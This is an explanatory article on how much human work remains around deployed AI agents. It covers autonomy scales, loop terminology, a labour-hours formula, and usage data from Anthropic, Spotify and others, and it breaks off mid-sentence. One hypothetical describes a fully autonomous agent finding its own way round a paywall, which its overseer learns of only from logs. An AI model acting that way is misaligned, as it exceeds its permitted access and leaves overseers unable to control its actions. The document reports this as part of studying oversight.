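# Human involvement in deployed AI agents, from reduced review to unattended operation

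## Agents, autonomy and the roles a person can take

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records, unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text for a person to decide what to do with. Software developers took up agents first, and businesses now use them in customer service, sales and finance, often with the claim that the agents work on their own. Judging such a claim requires finding out what people still do around the agent, but people don't yet agree on the terms for describing this.

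Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition describes models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's wording requires independence, so a system that asks permission at every step might not qualify. The tool-based definition above, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, avoids this difficulty because it leaves open how involved a person is in the work.

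### One bug fix, from request to release

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for shipping. A developer describes the fault to a coding agent and asks for a fix. The agent searches the code for the shipping calculation and opens three files. Then it stops and asks whether orders still awaiting payment should get the corrected price. The developer says yes. The agent runs the shop's automated tests, rewrites a few lines in one file, adds a test that would have caught the fault, and runs the tests again. A second developer reads the change and approves it, and an automated pipeline releases it to the live site.

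A *tool call* is a single action that the agent takes through a tool, such as a search, file opening, edit or test run. Here there were eight. A *turn* runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The question about unpaid orders ended one turn and the answer began another. An *intervention* is any point at which a person approves, answers, corrects, stops or takes over from the agent. Here there were two, the first developer's answer and the second developer's approval. The *item* is the unit of work to be counted, here the code change. For an insurer it might be a claim, and for a help desk a support request.

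How independent the agent appears depends a good deal on the unit counted. Nobody approved any of the eight tool calls, so counting by tool call would show an agent working alone, while counting by item would show that people handled the only item.

### Why autonomy is not capability

Capability is what an agent can get done, and developers usually measure it as a success rate on test tasks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, and a weak one can have a lot of autonomy on a simple, well-bounded job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised in the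 background all day with only a calculator as a tool has high autonomy and low agency.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how much autonomy can vary even when the model, the bug and the finished code are the same. Anthropic's *permission modes* page describes settings that determine when the agent must show a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. With no other rules in place, the shipping fix would bring up about four prompts, two for the edits and two for the test runs. A mode that accepts edits automatically would leave only the test runs to approve. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place, and the routine prompts disappear. Another mode bypasses nearly all the checks.

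Feng and colleagues call an agent's autonomy a design decision, which leaves it mostly to the developer. Anthropic describes it as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model may stop to ask a question, the user may turn off approval prompts or interrupt, and the product makes some of these actions easier than others. This second account fits practice better, though the developer's share is probably larger than "co-constructed" suggests, because users who never open the settings keep the defaults. In February 2026 Claude Code by default required users to approve each action. Current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, so a user could get a more autonomous agent just by updating the software. Auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In organisations that apply a configuration for HIPAA, the American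 health-privacy law, sessions still start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

If autonomy belongs to the deployment, an assessor ought to find much of it outside the model. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, look for it in the orchestration code, the program that runs the agent. They score that code for the agent's possible impact and the oversight around it without giving the agent a task, which saves money and avoids the risks of a live trial. Feng and colleagues accept this as a preliminary check but object that code does not capture how user and agent interact. They propose running the agent on test tasks with increasing amounts of help, starting from none, and rating it by the least help it needs to reach a chosen success rate. But this rating mixes the two properties they set out to separate, since an agent may need a person because it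 is weak or because its developer built it to consult one.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels, each named for the role that it leaves to the user.

| Level and role | Who does the work | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | Make every decision, call on the agent for subtasks, accept or refuse its suggestions |
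| 2. Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the plan, change the agent's work, take over at any point |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and seeks advice | Give preferences and expertise, pause the agent, request changes, but not necessarily take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent does the work and stops only at obstacles or consequential actions | Approve or refuse, supply passwords, set in advance which actions need approval |
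| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | Read the activity logs and use an emergency off switch |

The paper's worked example gives one agent the same request at every level of autonomy, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out. The person's role determines how a paywalled article is handled. An operator does the browsing, with the agent suggesting search terms and summarising on request, so the operator would run into the paywall directly. The agent tells a collaborator that it cannot read the article, and the collaborator decides whether to obtain it or skip it. The agent may ask a consultant for sign-in details and also ask which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. It asks an approver only for the sign-in details, and ignores whatever it still cannot open. It asks an observer for nothing and finds some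 way round the paywall, which the observer could learn of only from the log.

Consultant and approver are easy to confuse because both receive questions from an agent that otherwise works on its own. The agent asks a consultant open questions, such as what the final report should achieve, whereas it asks an approver to confirm a choice it has already made, such as the report's format. An approver who has stopped paying attention can keep confirming, and Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved design problem.

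"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" calls a Level 5 agent "fully autonomous" and suggests that the risks of building one probably outweigh the benefits in most cases. It allows for exceptions, such as a closed test environment or material so complex that human involvement would introduce errors. Even at this level, a person has a log and an off switch, so "fully autonomous" does not mean that no people are involved.

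### In, on and out of the loop

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. The field's central idea was *supervisory control*, in which a computer handles short stretches of the work by itself under restricted conditions, while a person gives it instructions, watches, and occasionally reprograms it or operates the machine directly. The developer with the coding agent is in much the same position as an operator who orders an arm to unscrew a nut and keeps a hand near the stop button.

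Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation had many successors. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from that scale to the five roles of Feng and colleagues. The intermediate steps are the work of Parasuraman and colleagues, who distinguished types of automation as well as levels, and the SAE levels of driving automation, which gave regulators and carmakers a common scale.

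Most public discussion uses a coarser vocabulary, in which a person is in, on or out of "the loop". An early definition comes from Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, which in 2012 described "human-in-the-loop weapons" as robots that can "select targets and deliver force only with a human command". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an argument about the US Defense Department's use of AI, cites that definition and defines the three terms more generally. A human *in* the loop takes a direct part in the process, a human *on* the loop oversees an otherwise automated process, and a human *out of* the loop has no part in it.

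*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which being in the loop and being on the loop differ in kind, not just in the degree of involvement. The process cannot produce any output without the contribution of a person in the loop. A person on the loop stands outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, change or override its result. This oversight may happen in real time, periodically through logs and audits, or in advance.

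A practical way to apply the distinction is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the shipping fix never reaches the site because the second developer never opens it, that developer is in the loop. If the fix goes out unless someone objects, the developer is at most on the loop. The answer can differ between actions in the same system. An approver at Level 4 is in the loop for a payment that needs consent but outside it for a file edit that does not.

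*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses "human in the loop" more loosely, for people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. By that definition, a company could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop because someone labelled examples for the system, even if nobody looks at what it does now. The phrase is of little use in a product description unless the reader knows which person it refers to and what that person can delay or stop.

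### The people outside the scale

The five levels describe the relationship between one user and one agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 30 widely used agents, and few fit neatly on one level. ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its user, ranged from Level 2 to Level 4. Companies use business platforms to build agents for their own routine work. While an employee sets up the triggers, permitted actions and safeguards, the platform's AI help is typically at Level 1 or 2. Once the resulting agent is running, it often operates at Levels 3 to 5.

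The software company HubSpot has an agent builder called Breeze, whose agents reach Level 5 when a change in the data triggers them. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, but it is hard to name anyone who did so here. The employee who wrote the rule that triggers the agent may have written it months earlier. That employee has more influence over what the agent does than anyone watching it run, but a rating of the running agent does not include the work of writing the rule.

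A low autonomy level does not guarantee that a person is involved either. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, which is common when several agents work together. An agent that acts only on another agent's orders is at Level 1, yet the items it handles can go from start to finish without a human seeing them.

Even where the user is human, the scale gives one person two jobs, using the agent and overseeing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes that approval prompts blur the distinction between user and overseer. In the shipping example, the developer who wants the bug fixed must also judge whether each command is safe. Many organisations would rather give those jobs to different people, but the scale has no separate role for an overseer.

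If the developer had been purely an observer of the shipping fix, with no prompts and no question about unpaid orders, Level 5 would describe that developer's role but not anyone else's. Someone would still have decided which files the agent may touch and which tests can block a release, and the second developer would still have read the change. If a test had blocked it, an engineer would have handled it as an *exception*, an item that the system passes to a person because it falls outside the limits. A security team might reread one change in twenty as a *sample audit*, and somebody would have to refund the customers if the fix turned out to be wrong. Usage data can also miss some of these roles, and Anthropic warns that an agent that appears to operate autonomously in its records may have human review downstream that the company cannot observe.

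*Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article that predates the current agents, describes the many roles people play around automated systems. It argues that policymakers should regulate the whole "human-in-the-loop system" and stop carelessly placing a person in the loop. An assessor also needs to consider the whole system, because "nobody handled this code change" is a different claim from "nobody has any part in running this system", and the user's role is not enough to establish either.

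## Counting human work: no human per item and no human in the system

An item passes with *no human per item* if no person sees it from start to finish, though people may run the system around it. There is *no human in the system* if no person has a routine part in its operation, including setting rules, handling exceptions, auditing and repair. The word "routine" is needed because people built all of these systems, so none would qualify if building them counted.

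"No human per item" describes a single item, so for a whole deployment it becomes the share of items handled without a human, such as 94% of insurance claims. "No human in the system" is either true or false of the whole deployment, and one employee who spends an hour every Friday adjusting the rules makes it false.

Readers can easily mistake a true statement about individual items for a statement about the whole system. Anthropic's customer story *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK* describes a coding agent that "operates autonomously from natural language prompt to merged pull request". (A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging adds it to the shared code.) That may well be true of a great many pull requests, but the story also credits the agent's automatic checks with "reducing manual review", which implies that some manual review remains, and somebody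 has to write the prompt.

### Fixing the item and drawing the boundary

An assessor first has to choose what counts as one item, because the choice can change the result. The shipping fix looked fully autonomous when counted by tool call but fully supervised when counted by code change. An item should be something that can go wrong on its own and whose outcome somebody relies on, like a claim or a code change. It also needs a start and an end. If a code change ends when the agent opens a pull request, the count misses the person who reviews it afterwards, so the end should be the release. The assessor should define the item, its start and its end before looking at any figures, and then keep to those definitions.

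The boundary drawn around the system also determines whose work is counted. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts two ways of measuring the time that AI saves. On the "stopwatch view", time saved is whatever the clock records. On the "ledger view", it is the difference between two whole workflows, each run until someone uses the output. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that would take ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The careless analyst saves more time on the stopwatch view, but someone else will eventually find the two wrong figures and have to deal with them. That person's work is not counted if the system's boundary includes only the analyst.

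Counting human work can greatly change a result. OpenAI announced in 2025 that frontier models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, "roughly 100x faster" than experts. Lijo points out that the GDPval paper reports a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails.

The boundary of an agent deployment should cover everyone whose paid work keeps items moving through the system or corrects them, including contractors and staff in other departments. It should exclude customers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) also separates affected people from those who delegate to an agent or operate it, because affected people may bear the consequences without having done either. An hour a customer spends on hold is a burden worth reporting, but only the work of the employee who answers the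 call counts as labour inside the system.

### Where the human work is

With the item and boundary settled, the assessor can list the human work by when it happens.

| When | Human work | In the shipping example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Writing rules and instructions, setting permissions, vetting tools or planned changes | Someone decides which files the agent may edit |
| During | Approving actions, answering questions, interrupting, taking over | A developer says that unpaid orders should get the corrected price |
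| After | Reviewing results, handling exceptions, auditing samples | A second developer reads the change |
| Around the items | Monitoring the system, repairing damage, answering complaints | Support staff refund customers if the fix is wrong |

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned tasks with the agent, and reviewed what it produced. They discussed review most and rarely watched the agent work, so a count of interruptions would miss most of what they do. The division into stages partly reflects the interview questions, which asked about each stage in turn. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when developers mostly gave agents small tasks.

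Work done before the agent starts is the easiest to misclassify. One developer in the study described constantly improving a file of base instructions for the agent. This is upkeep because it serves every later item. Others drafted a plan with the agent for a particular task, or wrote the crucial piece of code themselves and handed it over. That is work on the item, even if the agent then finishes without asking a question. The hours should also include every review of a code change. When an agent fixes a fault that a reviewer has found, it may change other things too, so developers felt they had to reread the whole result. One change can then involve three reviews.

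Checking one kind of human work reveals little about the others, because people see different things at different points. Zhu and Cai observe that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in one action's details, while an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. There is also some pressure to move oversight earlier. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cites a consensus paper from a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, according to which real-time oversight of highly autonomous systems "may be infeasible" and guardrails set before deployment deserve more research. If oversight does move earlier, the number of people per item could fall to zero while a sizeable team still works on the guardrails.

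### A formula for the hours

A simple formula turns the list into a quantity of labour:

H = F + N[e·t_e + (1 − e)·s·t_s]

H is the number of hours people work in a day, and N is the number of items. F is the fixed upkeep, which covers rules, monitoring, and the ordinary level of repair and complaints. A share e of the items reaches a person as exceptions, and each exception takes t_e hours. People audit a share s of the rest, at t_s hours each.

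Take an imaginary insurer with 10,000 claims a day. If staff review every claim at an average of one minute, they work 167 hours. The insurer then lets an agent settle most claims:

- 5% of claims are exceptions at 6 minutes each, which makes 500 claims and 50 hours.
- Staff audit 1% of the other 9,500 at 5 minutes each, which makes 95 claims and about 8 hours.
- Upkeep takes 40 hours.

The total is 98 hours. No person sees (1 − e)(1 − s), or 94%, of the claims, but labour has fallen by only 41%, from twenty-one full-time staff to about twelve.

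The gap between 94% and 41% comes from which claims the agent took over. If the 500 difficult claims always needed 6 minutes each, the other 9,500 must have taken about 44 seconds each for the overall average to be one minute. The agent took over the quick claims, left the slow ones to people, and added 48 hours of auditing and upkeep that the old arrangement didn't have. The 41% may slightly understate the reduction, since an office that reviews everything also needs someone to maintain the rules. If the old arrangement had 40 hours of upkeep too, the total would fall from 207 hours to 98, or by 53%.

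"No human in the system" would require H to be zero. Removing exceptions and audits isn't enough, because F would remain.

### What moves the result

The next table varies the exceptions and the upkeep and holds the other figures constant. Any entry above 167 hours means more human labour than reviewing everything.

| Exceptions (e) | Items that meet no person | Hours if F = 10 | Hours if F = 40 | Hours if F = 80 |
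|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 28 | 58 | 98 |
| 5% | 94% | 68 | 98 | 138 |
| 10% | 89% | 118 | 148 | 188 |
| 20% | 79% | 217 | 247 | 287 |

With 40 hours of upkeep, the saving disappears when exceptions reach about 12%, even though 87% of claims still pass without a person. The top right corner shows the same 98 hours as the original example, with far fewer exceptions but twice the upkeep. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that the share of claims passing without a person had risen from 94% to 98%, while its customer's staff worked the same hours as before.

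Upkeep doesn't shrink when volume falls, so the agent only begins to save labour at around 3,700 claims a day. At 1,000 claims a day, the original settings require 46 hours of work, compared with 17 for reviewing every claim. A pilot can therefore look worse than the full deployment would. It can also look better if the vendor's engineers do the upkeep and nobody counts their hours.

The time per exception should be checked as carefully as the number of exceptions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the American food-assistance programme, assumes that a person needs 5 minutes for each case the AI flags, whether or not it contains an error, and also tries 2.5 and 10. When people review only what the AI flags, the cost rises in direct proportion to the minutes per flag, but the number of errors they can correct stays the same. In the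 insurance example, the total also includes upkeep, so it rises less steeply, but doubling t_e to 12 minutes still raises it from 98 hours to 148.

An average can also hide very different kinds of exception. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), which estimates the cost of automating regulatory review in the nuclear industry, divides requests into tiers and assigns labour hours to each. Some of those hours remain for human review after automation. An assessor with good records should also count hours by tier. The nuclear estimate includes the remaining labour and computing charges but not fixed upkeep, so anyone using it for another system would have to add that.

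The formula's biggest simplification is that it treats e and s as independent. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tests a framework in which a fraud team may automate decisions only while it has enough recent audit evidence. On one set of transactions, with confirmed outcomes arriving three periods late, an audit rate of 5% left people reviewing 27.0% of all transactions, audits included. Raising the audit rate to 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence permitted more automation. Above that rate, the audits themselves began to dominate the total, which rose to 29.5% at an audit rate of 20% and 37.6% at 30%. On two other datasets, low audit rates left people reviewing nearly everything. Cutting audits to save labour can therefore increase the total review work. The later section on which work can go without review covers how to set the rate.

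The formula leaves out errors that nobody catches, unless they later appear in F as repair. Lijo's "break-even defect cost" accounts for them without an advance estimate of how much work an error will cause. The insurer saves 69 hours a day. If the new arrangement lets through ten more wrong claims a day than full review did, correcting them cancels the saving once each takes just under seven hours. A wrong address probably takes minutes to correct, while a wrongly refused claim that goes to a lawyer could take days.

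### Unattended runs with a person at the merge

Dan Holloran, a software developer, has agents that start work five times a day without being asked, first at 1:05 a.m. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) explains that a coordinating agent on a small computer lists tasks from eight code repositories and gives each one to a worker agent. The worker writes the code, runs the repository's checks and sends the changed lines to a separate AI process for review. It may open a pull request only after it has corrected the code until the reviewer reports no issues.

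Nobody watches these runs, and the agents don't wait for anyone to respond, so this is unattended operation. But Holloran writes that "Nothing merges without me", and the agents' account cannot approve or merge anything. The share of items that pass with no human is zero if the item is a merged code change, but could be close to 100% if the item is a run. The merged change is the better choice, because a run that ends in an unopened pull request has not changed the shared code.

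In the formula, every pull request counts as an exception, so e is 1 and the labour depends on N and t_e. One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If that took three hours, Holloran spent at most five and a half minutes on each, on average. That is enough time to read a small change properly but not nearly enough for a large one. Holloran also files feature requests, answers questions that the agents have saved in a file, changes settings that only the owner can change, and reads the list of review findings that the agents decided to skip.

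Meiklejohn (2026), in *Babysitting the Agent*, gives a much wearier account of building an app with Claude. Meiklejohn clicks through every finished feature to find out what doesn't work. Automatic hooks replace reminders to the agent about particular rules, but Meiklejohn still has to test the result by hand. Both developers have a person involved in every item, so the share of items without a human is zero for both and can't distinguish the two arrangements. The number of minutes a person spends on each item might distinguish them.

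### A change vetted once and applied thousands of times

Spotify changes code across thousands of repositories with a system called Fleetshift. An engineer writes a transformation, such as one that replaces an outdated function call, and can preview its edits and run the affected repositories' tests beforehand. The configuration goes through the usual code review. Fleetshift then opens a pull request in each repository, and if the engineer has chosen automatic merging, the change merges as soon as the tests pass. In 2022 Fleetshift created more than 270,000 pull requests, of which 77% merged automatically and people merged another 11%.

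About three-quarters of the pull requests were merged without a person looking at them individually, but every transformation had a human author. Either can correctly be counted as the item, but the pull request is more informative if a sound transformation can still break some repositories, and Spotify's precautions suggest that it can. A monitoring service links failed releases to recent automatic merges and alerts the engineers responsible. Automatic merges happen only during the working hours of the team that owns the code, presumably so that someone is there if they go wrong. The most critical repositories have to pass extra checks, and teams had opted out about 50 repositories, with a documented reason for each. These precautions involve human work outside the individual items, and much of that work belongs in F.

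Those transformations were ordinary programs, which apply the same logic everywhere. Vetting an instruction to an AI agent once gives less assurance, since the agent may write a different edit in each repository. Spotify now uses an agent for complex changes precisely because fixed scripts ran into too many special cases. *No human per item* is therefore a riskier arrangement for these changes than for the old ones, even with the same amount of vetting. (A later section works through a system at Meta that merges code changes without a human reviewer.)

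Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million merged maintenance changes, "the vast majority auto-merged with no human in the loop". The loop here is the path of one pull request. Engineers still choose the targets, schedule the changes and look at the pull requests that need attention. Even so, a migration that used to occupy hundreds of teams for weeks or months can now take one engineer a few days. Spotify's developers, most of them working with AI agents, also open pull requests 76% more often, so there is more to review. An assessor will count that extra reviewing only if the boundary is drawn around Spotify's engineering department rather than around Fleetshift.

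A share of pull requests also does not measure a share of labour. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that around half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024 have come from this system. Many of them are routine updates to version numbers and configuration files, so the figure does not show that half of the engineering work was automated.

### One AI reviewing another

An AI reviewer does not count as a person, however independent it is of the agent that did the work. Holloran's reviewing process receives only the changed lines and none of the worker's reasoning. This is sensible because a model tends to agree with itself, but Holloran is still the first human to see the change. In the formula, an AI reviewer can lower e by settling items that would otherwise reach a person, or lower t_e by clearing up simple faults first. It also adds to F, because somebody has to check the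 reviewer.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates the labour involved in having audio language models score voice agents' conversations. A trained person needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute session on eight dimensions, so three raters who each score 100 sessions a week work about 35 hours in total. The AI judges cost a few dollars. People would still score the two dimensions that are hardest to agree on and spot-check 10% of the rest. Taken literally, this plan means a person still scores part of every session, although the hours fall steeply. The paper calls its figures a "directional internal estimate", and they are best used as an illustration.

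A person can reasonably be counted as reviewing an item if they looked at enough of it to be able to reject it for a reason the AI reviewer had missed. Reading only the AI reviewer's verdict does not meet this test.

### A person who could intervene but never does

Suppose the insurer has an employee monitor claims on a screen, with a button that stops the agent, and the employee doesn't press it all month. The number of interventions is zero, but the employee's hours still belong in F, so there is a human in the system. There is also a human per item if the employee read each claim as it came up on the screen, but not if the screen showed only a green light and a running total.

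Zhu and Cai warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control". A month without interventions could mean that the agent made no mistakes, or that the employee had stopped paying attention. The second explanation is plausible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people who oversee agents report difficulty staying actively engaged. The insurer can't tell which explanation is right from the number of interventions, but it could find out by slipping in some faulty claims.

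*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for classifying AI systems, scores *independence from intervention* and *independence from oversight* separately, each from 0 to 5. The intervention scale runs from systems that need continuous human intervention to function to systems that function without any. The oversight scale starts at continuous monitoring. At level 3 a person assesses the result of every mission, at level 4 there are regular audits afterwards, and at level 5 people look back only to investigate accidents and incidents. The two scores can differ, for instance when the law requires someone to monitor a system that rarely needs help. The insurer's agent would score near the top for independence from intervention and at the bottom for independence from oversight.

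The framework's worked examples include four versions of a robot that inspects solar farms. The third and fourth both score level 4 on intervention because a person steps in only when the robot calls for help in an emergency. The third scores 3 on oversight because an operator reviews its data after every mission, while the fourth scores 5 because the operator downloads data only after a mission has failed. A single autonomy level would probably hide this difference, which determines how soon anyone would notice that a robot was completing its missions but overlooking cracked panels.

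A second example is CLARA, a telephone assistant that talks to patients after surgery. Its scores on the two scales move in opposite directions. The first three versions score 4 on intervention and 2 on oversight. The fourth, which can also order tests and prescribe medicine, scores 5 on intervention and 1 on oversight, because its wider powers require more checking. The 5 is hard to accept, because Porter and colleagues mention in justifying it that a clinician chooses which patients to call, follows up the ones CLARA flags, and signs off its later actions as regulation requires. If each prescription counts as an item, that sign-off involves a person in every one. Porter and colleagues reach level 5 by looking mainly at the call itself, during which nobody intervenes.

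The two scores record how often people act or look, not how long they spend, and they leave out most upkeep by engineers. The scores are useful for describing what kind of human work there is, and the formula is useful for describing how much. Both depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. One person who tried out INSYTE asked whether the user of a clinical decision-support tool is part of the system, and Porter and colleagues reply that this takes judgement. They are right, but anyone comparing two products has to draw the boundary the same way for both.

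## How far coding agents run before a person steps in

Most of the public data on how long agents work alone comes from programming. In Anthropic's study of February 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on the company's public API, which thousands of customers use to run Claude inside their own software. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The API covers many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so the study examined these tool calls individually. In Claude Code, the study's other source, the company can follow a session from start to finish, time the turns and count the interruptions. Claude classified the data from both sources because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting it themselves.

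### How long a turn lasts

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. It ranged between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly steady. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. The number of users doubled by mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Neither reason involves the model's capabilities.

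Turn length is also an awkward measure of autonomy for more mechanical reasons. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, so Anthropic's fast mode, which generates output 2.5 times as quickly, could cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes without making the agent any less independent. Subagents also shorten turns by working on parts of a job at the same time, while more ambitious tasks and wasted effort lengthen them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which would look like impressive independent work if judged by running time alone.

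A turn also ends when the agent finishes, so the 45-second median may mostly reflect small requests. It doesn't show how long people will let an agent run before they become uneasy and step in.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which removes all permission prompts, in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

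Refusing a prompt and interrupting the agent are two ways of raising the same objection, so the two numbers are consistent. They would contradict each other if both measured trust. If the agent fixing the shipping charge is about to edit the wrong file, a new user gets a prompt and refuses the edit. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off sees the edit happening and has to interrupt. As people stop approving each action, they have to interrupt to make the corrections they used to make by refusing.

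Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. That is plausible, but the study also offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from a person. Manual approval was also still the default, so some of the shift came from people changing a setting they disliked, and users who joined after the default changed in August 2026 may show a different pattern. The people with 750 sessions were also unusual. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. Some of them were probably more willing than most to let an agent run from the beginning.

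The records don't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% or so of experienced users' turns. The same is true of the insurer's case, where nobody pressed the stop button. A later section covers the separate question of whether people catch mistakes when they approve each action.

Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also paused more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 pauses and 500,000 interruptions by reason.

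| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why a person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
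| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Better preparation would let an agent run longer by removing the stops for passwords and perhaps some of the stops to clarify vague requests. The largest group, stops to ask the person to choose between approaches, is harder to remove because the choice often depends on what the person wants. An agent can be told to choose for itself, but the person may not want what it chooses.

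Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Fewer interventions therefore don't necessarily mean neglect. However, the staff know the tool unusually well, and even in December a typical session did not run unattended.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its API. Of these, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

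The 80% figure includes safeguards that don't require a person, such as a permission rule that stops an agent from deleting files. The 73% figure is a closer measure of human involvement, but it is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a call as having human involvement when there was none. A typical example is a system that moderates users' messages, where the text contains a person's words but that person isn't steering the agent. If one in ten of the "human" labels were wrong in this way, the true share would be 66%. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound.

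The bound applies only to human involvement that appears in the context of the call. Suppose an agent drafts refusal letters overnight, and a clerk reads and signs each one in the morning. The API records show the drafting but not the clerk's review, so every call would correctly count as having no human involved. Cases like this make the 73% too low as an estimate of how much work a person eventually sees.

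Linking the agent's records to what happens afterwards would help. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish Research, a vendor's research arm, combines usage records from Claude Code with activity on GitHub, where many teams review and merge their code. An organisation assessing its agents could do the same with its own records, and could include the clerk.

The percentages are shares of tool calls, not of deployments. Suppose a coding agent makes 98 tool calls with a developer present, and two email agents make one call each with nobody involved. A person is involved in 98% of the calls but only one of the three deployments. The sample gives the most weight to agents that take many small steps, which favours coding. It also mixes real work with tests. Cryptocurrency trading had one of the highest autonomy scores in the study, 7.7 out of 10, but Anthropic can't tell whether anyone executed the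 trades.

People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is consistent with the finding that people interrupt Claude Code more on complex tasks, because involvement is measured as a share of tool calls. A person who approves both steps of a two-step edit is involved in 100% of the calls, while a person who steps in twenty times during a 200-step job does far more work but is involved in perhaps 10%. Anthropic adds that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence.

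### Time horizons and the "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang." It points to its own staff's results and to the length of the longest turns, which grew smoothly and didn't jump when new models came out. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes at the time of writing.

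The five-hour time horizon and the 42-minute turn measure different things. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon by how long a human expert takes to complete a task, not by how long the agent runs. An agent might finish a five-hour task in 40 minutes, in which case a 42-minute turn would use its whole horizon. Anthropic says the two figures aren't directly comparable and that METR tests models without human interaction or real consequences, but it still treats them together as evidence of an overhang, or unused capability.

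The 50% matters as well. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. In simplified form it is:

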